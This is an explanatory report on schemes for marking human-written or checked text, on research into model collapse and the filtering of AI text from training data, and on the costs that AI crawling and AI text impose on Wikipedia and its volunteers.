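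ProudlyHuman, founded by Trevor Woods and Alan Finkel, Australia's former chief scientist, requires a declaration from applicants and also tests their text. According to the Reuters Institute, applicants verify an email address and phone number and declare that they used no more than minimal AI. Several detectors then examine the text, a person reviews unclear cases, and applicants can appeal. ProudlyHuman tells those who fail only that it "could not confirm" human authorship, which fairly describes what a detector can establish. It also checks that the published version is the one it tested.

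Books By People certifies publishers. According to Bad Banana Books' *Books by people vs books by AI* (2025), a publisher promises to produce only human-written books and accepts regular spot checks, which include a review of its editorial practice. If 5 of a publisher's 50 books were AI-written and inspectors chose 5 at random, they would have a 42% chance of picking at least one AI-written book, which they would still have to recognise. Repeated checks would improve the odds. Certifying publishers would suit a commercial encyclopedia, which has an editorial office to inspect.

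### Records of the writing process

Some software records how a text was produced. Grammarly Authorship, for example, sorts the text in a document by its source, such as typing or pasting. Grammarly's listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, presents the tool as a way for students to show that their work is their own without relying on AI detection.

*Proof of Process* (Condrey, 2026) proposes a common format for tamper-evident records of how a document changes over time, without storing its content or the writer's keystrokes. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF, by David Condrey, whose company Writerslogic works on such records. An extension by Condrey lets several authors each attest to their own part, which is closer to how an encyclopedia is written.

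Condrey (2026) points out in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* that a record of typing can show that a person operated the keyboard, but not that they composed the words. Newton told Bartz that software can also imitate human typing in general, but that imitating a particular person is harder. To benefit from that difficulty, a writer would have to provide a typing sample and then always write in the same monitored program. Bartz objected that a company would then be watching everything she wrote.

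| Scheme | What a valid mark shows | What a dishonest applicant has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Human Authored | An identified author made a legally binding promise | Sign a false declaration |
| Verify My Writing | A detector scored the text at 95 or more on a certain day | Submit AI text that the detector misses |
| ProudlyHuman | The author made a declaration and the text passed a review | Make a false declaration and pass the review |
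| Books By People | The publisher made a promise and accepts spot checks | Keep AI-written books past the inspectors |
| Writing-process record | Someone or something entered the text gradually in a certain program | Copy in text composed elsewhere |

None of these schemes tests whether the text is accurate.

### A signature that accepts responsibility

Tao (2025), in *HGCP* (Human-Generated Content Protocol), proposed a signature for people willing to vouch for a text. Qiwen Tao, an independent researcher, submitted the protocol as an individual Internet-Draft, which expired in October 2025 and is not an IETF standard.

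The signature contains a name or pseudonym, the time, a hash of the text and a statement that the signer takes responsibility for the text. Signers should also list the tools they used. A signer may have used AI, despite the protocol's name. One sample signature lists "ChatGPT + manual edits", and Tao acknowledges using ChatGPT to write the first version of the protocol draft.

For a developer, an HGCP signature therefore provides someone to hold responsible for the text, if it uses a name or a pseudonym with a history. It isn't evidence that a person wrote the text. Because signers don't vouch for accuracy, it isn't evidence of checking either. Tao concedes that an attacker could attach large numbers of invented signatures to AI text, and leaves it to websites to limit this.

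The draft also gives signers a reason to conceal AI use. Tao suggests a trust level of "high" for text signed as human and "medium-high" for human text with AI assistance. Nobody checks the labels, so an editor who admits to correcting a chatbot's paragraph on Arlow Bridge gets a lower rating than one who signs such a paragraph as human.

### Attestations that travel with a dataset

A signature on a web page may get lost when a developer extracts the text. In April 2026, the newsletter Data Leverage proposed attaching attestations to the datasets that developers buy or download. In its main example, a medical publisher attests that a physician wrote a textbook chapter and that the chapter is in a specific part of a training corpus. An outside auditor confirms this, and the record links to the models trained on that part.

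The same fields could record a check of an encyclopedia article:

| Field | Possible entry for Arlow Bridge |
|---|---|
| Subject | One revision of the article, in a named dataset |
| Attester | The county library |
| Contributor | A librarian |
| Claim | The opening and closing years match the county history |
| Evidence | The page number in the book and a hash of the revision |
| Verifier | An auditor who repeats a sample of the library's checks |
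| Disclosure | Only the auditor can see the librarian's name |

This record is more useful to a developer than a seal of human authorship, because it lists the source and the facts that someone checked. It would also work for the chatbot's corrected paragraph. But the developer would have to keep the record linked to the text through every later step, including removing duplicates.

Data Leverage answers several objections to its own proposal. Buyers may not care about attestations, in which case demand would have to come from regulators or insurers. Companies may chase whatever is easy to count, such as the number of doctors who contributed, a problem Data Leverage expects careful design to limit but not end. Developers would also have to trust the certifiers instead of the AI companies. Easy counting is a serious problem for an encyclopedia, since a library paid per article would be tempted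 to check only one date in each.

### What standards bodies ask of contributors

Developers also value standards documents as reference text, and most of these have named authors. In February 2026, participants on the IETF's general mailing list debated requiring authors to disclose when they wrote an Internet-Draft with AI. Several supported disclosure. John Levine expected that the people whose drafts suffer most from AI "will lie about it", because their English is too poor to understand the rules or because their employer pays a bonus for published documents. One participant suggested two tick boxes, one to show whether the authors had used AI and one to show whether they had personally verified its output.

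*Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026) covers emails, slides and similar messages, but not the text of drafts or finished standards. The paper grew out of a disagreement. Chong Feng, who is not a native English speaker, works out a position alone, has an AI express it in English and checks that the result is faithful. Stephen Farrell recognised the AI style and stopped reading. The two agree that the IETF has no shared norms for such messages and should write guidelines. They tentatively advise people to be open about AI use, though someone on the mailing list warned that declarations could become as common and useless as cookie banners.

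*Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work* (2026) is advice from the Advisory Board of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. The board has endorsed it, but W3C and its members have not, so it doesn't bind contributors. According to a W3C announcement, it lists uses such as finding gaps in a document, risks such as subtle mistakes, and suggested safeguards. Phillip Long, a participant on a W3C mailing list, doubted that contributors should have to disclose AI use, given how much AI could help people who struggle with English.

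APNIC's *The emerging role of AI in governance discussion* (2026), a post on the Asia-Pacific internet address registry's blog, describes a shift over about two years from a strong presumption against AI text to suggestions that careful use may be a net benefit. A developer can't assume that people wrote every sentence of a new internet standard. The public record of engineers' reviews and objections is better evidence of a standard's quality than human authorship.

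W3C also hosts the AI Content Disclosure Community Group, which is working on labels for web text. Its categories are entirely human-authored, AI-assisted, AI-authored with human review, and fully automatic. These labels separate checked from unchecked AI text, but the local historian's correct paragraph on Arlow Bridge and the resident's wrong one would both get the "entirely human-authored" label. The IETF tick boxes also don't separate checked from unchecked human text, because the question about verification applies only to authors who used AI.

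### Anonymous volunteers

Wikipedia could ask editors for a declaration of human authorship whenever they save a substantial addition. If 15 of 100 new articles were AI-written and 3 of their authors admitted to breaking the ban, 12 of the 97 articles declared human-written would still be AI-written. The share would fall only from 15% to about 12%. Asking every editor about sources would be more useful, whether a person or an AI wrote the text, because an answer such as "county history, page 212" gives the next volunteer something to look up.

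Proof of personhood deals with a different problem, that of one person or program running many accounts. An issuer first checks that someone is a real person who hasn't already received a credential, for example by examining a passport or scanning an iris. The person's phone can then prove to a website that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The phone can also produce a code that stays the same on that website but is different on every other site.

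Wikipedia could use such codes to stop a blocked editor from returning under 50 new names, without learning anyone's real name. It could also shut out an AI agent unless a person lent it a credential. But the credential, like an account name, is not evidence of who wrote the text.

Named reviewers would be the most useful to developers, because their signatures are evidence that someone checked the article, and its writers can all stay anonymous. As with signed revisions, the difficulty is finding enough reviewers.

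The main objection to these identity schemes is that anonymity protects people. In March 2022, for example, police in Belarus arrested a prominent editor of Russian Wikipedia who had worked on its article about the invasion of Ukraine. Another objection is the loss of openness, since many people who edit without an account would probably not fix a wrong date if they first had to show a passport.

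Tao replies that responsibility doesn't require a legal name, because a pseudonym can earn trust through years of consistent signing. Wikipedia's accounts already work this way. Data Leverage proposes selective disclosure, as with the librarian whose name only the auditor sees. Some credentials disclose even less, revealing only that the holder is a person, but the issuer still knows who applied, and a hostile government could run the issuer or demand its records. Some people also lack the passport or suitable phone that a credential may require. A code that exposes a blocked editor's new account would also link the accounts of an editor who uses a separate one for dangerous subjects.

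Wikipedia could make the marks voluntary, so that nobody has to identify themselves to edit. But if developers repeated signed articles six times in training and used unsigned ones once, editors who were afraid to sign would have less influence on what models learn. More of these editors would be writing about violent governments than about safe subjects such as bridges.

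## Does filtering out AI text improve the next model?

A developer has reason to repeat signed articles in training, or to drop unsigned ones, only if doing so improves the model. Most of the evidence comes from small experiments in which models were trained on other models' output. The main experiments didn't use seals, credentials or edit histories, so they provide only indirect evidence of what such marks could do.

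### A model that learns from its own output

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) brought model collapse to wide attention. The paper describes an early stage, in which a model loses rare cases, and a late stage, in which its output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

The main cause is chance. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates it with a die. If ten rolls include no 2, a new die weighted to match those rolls can never show a 2. The chance that a given number is missing from ten rolls is (5/6)¹⁰, or 16%, so on average about one of the six numbers disappears in the first round, and it can't come back. The same happens to rare facts. If one sentence in a million mentions Arlow Bridge, a random sample of a million sentences has a 37% chance of not mentioning it. Much of what a model can learn from an encyclopedia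 is this rare.

In their language test, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block with another 64 tokens. The continuations formed an artificial dataset of the same size, which they used to train the next model, and so on for nine generations.

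OPT-125m started with a perplexity of 115 on real Wikipedia text. Training on the real articles lowered it to 34, which means the model predicted the next token about as badly as someone guessing among 34 equally likely ones. When later generations saw none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

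In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, and the damage was minor. This version used ten passes through the data instead of five, so the 10% may not explain the whole difference. But it is closer to a developer's real situation, because crawls from before ChatGPT still exist.

The discussion in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* suggests that AI companies share the information needed to tell where web text came from. It warns that otherwise, training new models may become harder for anyone without old web crawls or direct access to human writing.

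### Keeping the original text

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that each generation's output replaces the earlier data. They thought it more realistic that new text is added to the old. They trained series of small models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. Each model generated a new dataset as large as the original. In some series the new data replaced the old, and in others the researchers added it to all the earlier data.

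They also analysed a much simpler case, in which each model fits a linear equation to noisy data from the previous model. The table shows both results. Loss measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better.

| What the next model learns from | Loss of the fourth language model (the first had 1.82) | Error of the tenth linear model (the first had 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 2.39 | 10 |
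| Only the previous model's output, but as much text as in the last row | 2.18 | 2.9 |
| The original data and every earlier model's output | 1.74 | 1.5 |

The mathematics of the linear case explains the difference. Every generation introduces some random error. Under replacement, each new error adds its full amount to the total. When data accumulate, the second dataset is only half of what the next model sees, the third is a third, and so on. The errors shrink in the same proportion, and because the measure squares them, the total is

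1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. The middle row shows that a larger amount of AI text is not enough without the original.

The loss of 1.74 is better than the first model's 1.82, but the first model had only a quarter as much text to learn from and fewer training steps. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original data, TinyStories, so the experiment shows the benefit of keeping that data but does not test whether human authorship matters.

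Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran the same comparison with models that generate pictures of faces, and the results are a reason for caution. Accumulating data slowed the decline greatly, but the error still rose a little, and the later faces no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. An average score can therefore stay nearly the same while uncommon details disappear. For example, a language model that no longer contained information about Arlow Bridge would have almost the same loss as before.

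A developer who keeps dated copies of text from before ChatGPT and adds newer text is accumulating data in this sense, so complete collapse is unlikely. The more realistic worries are false statements and a gradual loss of rare material.

### Weighting text by a detector's score

In both experiments, the researchers knew which text came from a model. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) studied what a developer can do without that knowledge in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*. Their study is the closest existing test of a provenance signal, although the signal is only a detector's estimate of whether a model wrote the text.

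They first repeated the older kind of experiment, in which each model trains only on the previous generation's output, and found that the rise in perplexity depended heavily on how the model chose its words. Shumailov and colleagues had used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. With beam search, the perplexity of SmolLM2, a small open model, rose from 13.4 to 88.9 over nine generations. When the model instead drew each token at random according to its probabilities, perplexity rose only to 14.8. People rarely use beam search for open-ended writing, so the jackrabbits are probably an extreme case. However, random drawing still doubled the perplexity of the older GPT-2, from 29.3 to 58.6.

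The main experiment mixed human and AI text:

1. The researchers cut the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-2 into chunks of 512 tokens. A model read the first half of each chunk and wrote a new second half.
2. They put these chunks in a pool with the original ones. In one setting half of the pool was human-written, and in two others a third was.
3. A detector gave each chunk a probability q that a machine had written it.
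4. Software drew a new training set from the pool at random, giving each chunk the weight

 w = (1 − q)ᵇ / (the sum of (1 − q)ᵇ over all chunks).

5. They fine-tuned the next model on this set and repeated the process up to generation 9.

The exponent b is at least 1, and a higher value favours human-looking text more strongly. If the detector gives the local historian's paragraph on Arlow Bridge a q of 0.2 and the chatbot's draft a q of 0.9, the software is 8 times as likely to draw the historian's paragraph when b is 1, and 64 times as likely when b is 2. The software draws one and a half times as many chunks as the pool contains, so it takes some repeatedly, up to a limit of ten times each.

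The detector was trained on the output of 27 language models. It was right about 95% of the time on familiar kinds of text and 86% on new subjects and a model missing from its training data, GPT-4. The method doesn't need a perfect detector, because a wrong score only makes a chunk of text more or less likely to appear in the training data for the next model.

Drayson and colleagues compared the weighted models with models trained on the entire pool. The table gives the final difference for the equal mixture. "Top-k" means that the model drew only from the 50 most likely tokens, and "temperature" means that it picked likely tokens slightly more often.

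| Model and way of writing | Perplexity (lower is better) | Correctly predicted tokens | Variety of wording | Similarity to human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, plain random drawing | −25.7% | +1.0% | −0.7% | +16.4% |
| GPT-2, top-k | −4.5% | +1.5% | +3.6% | +1.4% |
| SmolLM2, top-k | −2.5% | +0.5% | +6.1% | +6.0% |
| SmolLM2, temperature | −1.5% | +0.3% | +11.2% | −10.5% |

Training on the whole pool made the models worse from one generation to the next, and weighting stopped this. The gain was large in only one case, and in the last row the output became more varied but less like human text. Perplexity improved less for SmolLM2, the newer and larger of the two models. That could mean filtering matters less for better models, but two model families are too few to tell.

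The researchers also trained models on the human chunks alone, as someone with a perfect detector would. The weighted models trained on the equal mixture did slightly better than these human-only models. The published abstract reports the same result for four models with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and Drayson and colleagues see it as evidence that some AI text is useful.

The result could also come from the amount of training. The pool contains twice as many chunks as the human text alone, and the software draws 1.5 times as many chunks as the pool contains, or three for every human chunk. Going by this description, the weighted models had three times as many training examples as the models trained only on human text, and many of those examples were repeated human chunks. A fairer comparison would repeat the text for the human-only models as well.

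In one of the settings where a third of the text was human, including AI text from all earlier generations instead of only the latest made little difference. This seems to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, but they let the dataset grow and always kept all of the original text, while Drayson and colleagues held the amount of text and the human share fixed. The two results are consistent if the benefit comes from the original text and not from the older AI text.

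The experiment differs greatly from training on a real corpus. The largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned existing models instead of training new ones from scratch. WikiText-2 has about two million words, while the Olmo mix has 5.9 trillion tokens. At least half of the pool was AI text, compared with about 24% of web pages. All of that AI text came from earlier versions of the same model, which continued passages that people had begun. AI text on the web comes from many chatbots, and publishers may have edited it to escape detection.

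The experiment also didn't test whether the models' statements were true. A continuation that gives 1876 as the year the bridge opened has nearly the same effect on perplexity as one that gives 1874. The detector would probably favour the resident's paragraph with the wrong year over the chatbot's corrected one.

Developers could still use the same formula with better evidence. They could assign a q close to 0 to text from a copy dated before ChatGPT, and a q close to 1 to text with a detected watermark. Everything else would keep the detector's score. Even an inconclusive mark could be useful, since the formula works with any degree of confidence.

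### AI text that developers choose

Developers of recent models add AI text on purpose, which suggests that it isn't always harmful. Meta's *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), the largest study of the practice, compared more than 1,000 models. It tested ordinary web text, web text rephrased by a model, and textbooks written by a model.

A mix of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone when the dataset was large. Rephrased text on its own was no faster than web text, and textbook-style text on its own was notably worse in many subject areas. The best share of rephrased text was about 30%. Rephrasing with a model larger than about 8 billion parameters didn't reliably help, so the gain probably doesn't come from copying a stronger model's knowledge.

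Synthetic data could also raise a model's test scores by leaking the test questions. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) checked for this by searching generated documents for ten-token sequences that also occur in the tests. In the worst case, 5,991 of about 10.5 million documents (0.057%) had a match. The search would miss questions the model had reworded, but copied questions can't explain much of the benefit.

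Makers of small models have adopted the practice too. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a Turkish model with 151 million parameters whose training data included synthetic stories, web text and mathematics. In the last stage, a quarter of the text came from Turkish Wikipedia as of August 2026 and two web crawls from 2026. The listed cleaning steps remove duplicates and test questions and mask personal data such as phone numbers. None separates human writing from AI text, so unverified AI text in those sources could end up in the training data.

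There is less evidence on AI text that enters a corpus by accident. In 2024 FineWeb's developers counted phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "as a large language model", in successive Common Crawl releases, from which they had filtered their public corpus. The phrases became more common from 2023 onwards, but small models trained on those crawls did no worse on standard tests than models trained on earlier ones. This is some evidence that accidental AI text does little harm, but the crawls also differ in other ways, the share of AI text has grown since, and standard tests include few questions about obscure facts.

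The sites where AI text appears also matter. Visokay and colleagues found that the least connected sites, mostly those of small businesses, local organisations and individuals, account for about 79% of the growth in AI text. If quality filters already discard many pages from these sites, a filtered corpus may contain much less AI text than the raw crawl. A developer could reduce the amount further by keeping only the most central sites, but would lose more than 97% of the web.

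Quality filters let some machine-made nonsense through. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tracked pages from Nepenthes, a program that traps AI crawlers in an endless maze of meaningless text. The text comes from a Markov chain, which picks each word based on the few words before it. Common Crawl saved 53 pages from one such maze in 2025, and one of them reached FineWeb. That page contains the phrase "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and FineWeb's language filter gave it a 98.5% confidence score for being English.

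One page is harmless in a corpus of that size. When the researchers reproduced FineWeb's filters, only 3% of the maze pages passed. But they found that such filters didn't separate defective text from clean text of the same kind, and concluded that developers need to check the content or its provenance. A fluent article about an invented flood would be much harder to filter out than the maze page.

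The results make sense if we distinguish AI text that a developer has selected and tested from AI text that entered the training data without those checks, such as an AI news site's article on Arlow Bridge. The collapse experiments also used unselected output, and Shumailov and colleagues warn against "indiscriminate" use.

However, selecting text doesn't check whether it is true. Nobody can read billions of rephrased tokens, and a page rephrased in better prose still repeats the original's errors. Meta's study measured how quickly models learned to predict text, not whether they became more truthful. The evidence therefore doesn't support removing all AI text, but it also doesn't show how much false statements in the remaining text matter.

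### Where the marks disappear

Even a reliable mark is useless if the developer's software deletes it. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) examines how headings and other formatting were treated in well-known corpora, and many provenance marks would be treated the same way.

C4, an early public corpus made from Common Crawl, kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. This removed every heading without one and would also remove most bylines, dates and lines such as "Human Authored". FineWeb's software reads the original HTML but outputs plain text. The DCLM team chose the extraction program for its corpus because it was eight times faster than the alternative. Meta removed all Markdown formatting for Llama 3 because it had found that the formatting harmed models trained mainly on web text.

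Developers made these choices for speed or better models, not to hide where text came from. But Freeburg points out that later filtering can't restore information lost during extraction. To recover it, developers have to go back to the source, which hardly any of them do.

| Mark | Step that can remove it | What a developer could save first |
|---|---|---|
| Edit history and review marks | Reducing a wiki to plain text | The revision number |
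| Content credential in a web page | Text extraction | The signer and the result of the check |
| Seal or byline | Text extraction or a line filter | The seal's registration number, the author's name |
| Signature in a PDF | Conversion to text | The signer and the result of the check |
| Early capture date | Removing duplicates, if the newest copy stays | The earliest date for the same wording |
| Watermark | Rephrasing | The detector's result |

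The last row is a special problem because rephrasing is one of the treatments that seem to help most. Once a model has rewritten a page, the old hash no longer matches, a watermark from the first model is probably gone, a seal of human authorship would be false, and the text has a new date. The content remains, including any false claim such as an invented flood, so a developer needs a link from each rephrased passage to its source.

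Some developers now have AI choose the cleaning steps. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) includes the instructions for a model that inspects sample documents for flaws. The instructions define high-quality text as "authentic human language", among other things, and list metadata and HTML as noise. A model that follows them may well delete a byline or credential, which is the best available evidence that a human wrote the text.

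Marks can also disappear when developers combine datasets. Longpre and colleagues describe large collections made from hundreds of smaller datasets, whose provenance often gets lost because there is no standard way to record it. They compared several existing tools and found that each lacks something important. Content credentials are verifiable, but they apply to single files and can't be used to search a corpus. Common Crawl is accurate and covers much of the web, but records little beyond the address, the time and the page itself. The descriptions on Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets, are uneven and often wrong because volunteers supply them. The Data Provenance Initiative, in which several of the researchers take part, is accurate but covers far less because it needs experts.

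Longpre and colleagues also list what a complete record should contain, including how people, organisations or models created the data, when they did so, and who has edited the record. The list has a general field for measures of quality, but none for whether a person has checked the text against its sources.

Current open corpora preserve some provenance. FineWeb keeps the time of each capture, which *Anti-AI in the Wild* used to match the maze page to its Common Crawl record to the second. Developers could also use capture times to filter by date. *The Common Pile* selects text by licence, and *ufakzeka-1* lists the licence of every source. Neither capture times nor licences show whether a person wrote or checked a page. Commercial developers may use detectors or watermarks without saying so.

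### What a decisive experiment would compare

A useful test would train two otherwise identical models, one on recent reference text that carries a mark and the other on the same amount of recent reference text that doesn't. This is hard to do well because marked and unmarked articles differ in other ways. Volunteers choose which articles to check, and they may prefer popular subjects or articles that are already good. If the model trained on checked articles did better, nobody could tell whether the checking was the reason.

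Researchers could avoid this by choosing recent articles at random and using the same ones several times:

| Text for the last stage of training | What a comparison with the first row would show |
|---|---|
| The articles as they are | – |
| The same articles, weighted by a detector | Whether guessing at authorship helps |
| The same articles after people have checked and corrected them | Whether human verification helps |
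| New articles on the same subjects by people working without AI, unchecked | Whether human authorship helps |

The computing for a small version of the experiment could cost about $160. The last stage of training for *ufakzeka-1*, which added the recent text, took two hours on one graphics processor, or about $8 at the list price, and the experiment would run each of four versions five times. The checkers' time would cost far more than the computing. A model of that size probably remembers too few facts for a good test, so the researchers would need larger models.

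A general quiz would be a poor measure of factual accuracy. Suppose AI wrote 15% of the unmarked articles, and 10% of the statements in those articles are wrong, compared with 2% elsewhere. Then 3.2% of the statements in the unmarked text are false. Checking would reduce that to 2% if it made the AI articles as accurate as the rest. A model that retains 60% of the statements it is trained on would answer 58.1% of questions correctly after training on the unmarked text and 58.8% after training on the checked text. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need to ask each model more than 70,000 questions.

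They could instead ask only about the statements that the checkers corrected, such as the year Arlow Bridge opened. If the model trained on the corrected articles answers correctly 60% of the time and the other model nearly always repeats the error, a few dozen questions are enough to show the difference. A separate set of questions about unchanged statements would show whether the corrections also affected the model's answers about other facts.

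Variety needs a longer test, because a single generation may lose too little to measure. Each model would write new reference articles, which would be added to the original ones in the next model's training text, as they would on the web. After several generations, the researchers could compare how varied the wording is and how many rare facts from the first articles the models still get right. They should report the two results separately, since Gerstgrasser and colleagues' image models kept most of their quality even after glasses had disappeared from the images.

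## Who pays for marking and checking

In an experiment with checked articles, the checkers' time would cost far more than the computing, and the same is true of provenance marks in everyday use. Volunteers do most of the checking on Wikipedia, and readers' donations fund most of the servers from which AI companies copy the checked text.

### Who bears each cost today

| Cost | Who bears it | What is known about its size |
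|---|---|---|
| Comparing text with its sources | Volunteers, and Wiki Education's staff for its own courses | Minutes to hours per article |
| Serving crawlers | The Wikimedia Foundation, and so mainly its donors | Bots cause 65% of the most expensive traffic |
| Signing keys, certificates and software | The publisher that signs | Small per article once the system works |
| Seals of human authorship | Usually the author | From $10 per title |
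| Detector licences | Whoever runs the detector, such as Wiki Education or a small press | $10 for a single scan and certificate, probably much less in bulk |
| False accusations | The accused writer | Lost work, time and reputation |

The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Wikimedia Foundation* reports nearly 300,000 Wikimedia volunteers and more than 65 million articles. That is over 200 articles per volunteer, and many volunteers never check other people's text. The researcher Sarah Gilbert moderates AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where experts answer history questions. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026), she describes keeping AI text out of such communities as a job "as grueling as it is fraught".

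The burden is heaviest in small languages. *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026), a paper by the think tank Open Future and Wikimedia's Swiss chapter, cites estimates by editors of four African-language Wikipedias that 40% to 60% of their articles are uncorrected machine translations. Administrators of the Greenlandic edition closed it in September 2025 because they considered its AI-generated text harmful to the language. Small-language editions are often the only structured source of text in their language, so AI developers depend most on the editions that have the fewest people to check them.

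### Crawlers and the cost of servers

From January 2024 to April 2025, the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media from Wikimedia grew by 50%, mostly because of bots. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic.

*Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a presentation by Petrillo and Müller of the foundation's product staff, explains the difference. The foundation has two primary data centres and five caching centres, which keep copies of recently opened pages. Most human readers want popular pages, so a caching centre can usually serve them. Crawlers follow every link, even to pages that nobody has opened for weeks, so more of their requests have to go to a primary data centre. If the two percentages cover the same traffic, the average bot page view causes about 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as a human one.

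Much of this cost has little to do with training on text. A developer who wants only Wikipedia's articles can download a dump, which costs little to serve. Crawlers that collect media files or request millions of pages one at a time cost more. Petrillo and Müller add that several teams in one company may collect the same data without knowing about each other, and that some crawlers ignore robots.txt.

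Donors have begun to ask why they should pay. *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports on an appeal that told British readers about rising hardware costs. Critics pointed to the Wikimedia Foundation's $328 million in assets. Those assets would cover about 20 months of its spending, which is a comfortable reserve but not enough to fund an encyclopedia indefinitely.

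### Fewer readers, editors and donors

Wikipedia recruits its editors and donors from its readers. Someone who notices a wrong date on a page can click "edit", and a few who do become regular volunteers. Readers also see the fundraising banners. Someone who gets the same information from a chatbot sees neither the edit button nor the banners. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports the Wikimedia Foundation's October 2025 warning that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and "fewer individual donors".

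Human page views fell by about 8% from 2024 to 2025. According to Tarkowski and Valdelli, the decrease averaged 11.7% in the first five months of 2026, and May's 12.4 billion human views were the lowest monthly total since the foundation began collecting this data in 2015. The foundation noticed the decline after improving its bot detection, so comparisons with earlier years may be less exact than they appear.

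AI is probably only part of the cause of the decline in Wikipedia's human traffic. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports a University of Washington estimate that AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, reduced search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%. Google disputes the measure. Search brought about 36% of Wikipedia's human traffic in 2025, so a 5% loss of referrals is about 2% of human traffic, or a quarter of the decline. People who ask a chatbot without searching first may account for some of the rest, and the foundation also blames social media.

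The effect on donations is uncertain too. If an 8% fall in views reduced the foundation's income by 8%, it would lose about $16 million a year. But its income reached a record in the year to June 2025 (Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe, 2025, *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue*). That year ended just as the decline was becoming visible, so the record is weak evidence about how the decline affects donations.

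Tarkowski and Valdelli offer Stack Overflow as a warning. Programmers asked more than 200,000 questions a month at the site's peak, and the number fell by over 75% after AI coding tools appeared. Wikipedia is less exposed because its editors can write about subjects nobody has asked about, whereas a Stack Overflow page begins with a question. Many of the readers who now get quick facts from a chatbot would never have edited Wikipedia. The loss of potential editors could still become serious after some years, because the experienced reviewers of the 2030s will come from today's new editors.

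### What a false accusation costs

An editor who is wrongly accused of using AI may lose an article, spend days defending it and remain under suspicion. None of this appears in anyone's budget, so an organisation choosing a detector can easily overlook it.

Marking and checking may burden people who write in a second language more than others. The best-known evidence is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by Chinese speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they rarely flagged essays by American eighth-graders. Most of the detectors looked for predictable wording, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to choose common words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the Chinese speakers' essays,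 the share flagged fell to about 12%, so a writer could avoid suspicion by using AI.

That 61% doesn't describe current detectors. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and found no bias against non-native speakers. Neither study tested encyclopedia articles, and both used AI text from models that are now several generations old. Anyone who uses a detector to judge people should test it on old writing of the same kind by second-language authors.

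Even a modest difference in false-flag rates would matter. Suppose a fifth of human authors write in a second language, and a detector wrongly flags 5% of their articles but 1% of everyone else's. The second-language authors would receive 56% of the false flags.

### An estimate of the hours

English Wikipedia grew from six million articles in January 2020 to seven million in May 2025, or about 187,000 a year. If a detector flags 15% of new articles, the lower of Pangram's estimates for early 2026, volunteers would have about 28,000 articles a year to check. The figures in the table are based on an hour for each article, ten minutes for each of the more than 30,000 references to AI-generated news sites that LaLIST reports, and a wage of $30 an hour if someone paid for the work.

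| Task | Hours | Cost at $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Check the flagged new articles | 28,000 a year | $840,000 a year |
| Check all new articles | 187,000 a year | $5.6 million a year |
| Check the references to AI-generated news sites | 5,000 once | $150,000 once |
| Check every existing English article | 7 million once | $210 million once |

At 1,700 working hours a year, the flagged articles would occupy about 16 full-time checkers and all new articles about 110.

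The assumption of one hour per article is the weakest part of the estimate. At 20 minutes each, the flagged articles would take about 9,400 hours a year. But an hour may be too little, judging by Wiki Education's review, in which about half of its staff spent a month on 178 articles. If seven people worked 150 hours each, they needed about six hours per article, which would raise the yearly total to 168,000 hours. They probably had other work that month, so six hours is more likely too high than too low. The estimate also leaves out new text in old articles, where much of Wikipedia's editing happens.

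By these figures, an organisation of the foundation's size can afford to check new articles. The Signpost (2026) reports that the foundation spent about $191 million in the year to June 2025, and checking every new English article would cost about 3% of that. Checking the existing encyclopedia once would cost more than the foundation spends in a year, and parts of it would be out of date before the checkers had finished.

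### The Enterprise contracts

In January 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity had become customers of Wikimedia Enterprise. Google had signed a contract in 2022. MediaPost's *Wikipedia Secures AI Deals With Amazon, Meta, Microsoft As Human Traffic Declines* notes that the announcement gave no financial terms. Tarkowski and Valdelli name Anthropic and OpenAI as the major model developers missing from the service's partners.

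Wikipedia's licence already gives everyone the right to use the articles. The customers pay for fast, high-volume access, a contract that guarantees the service, and articles in a form that software can easily read.

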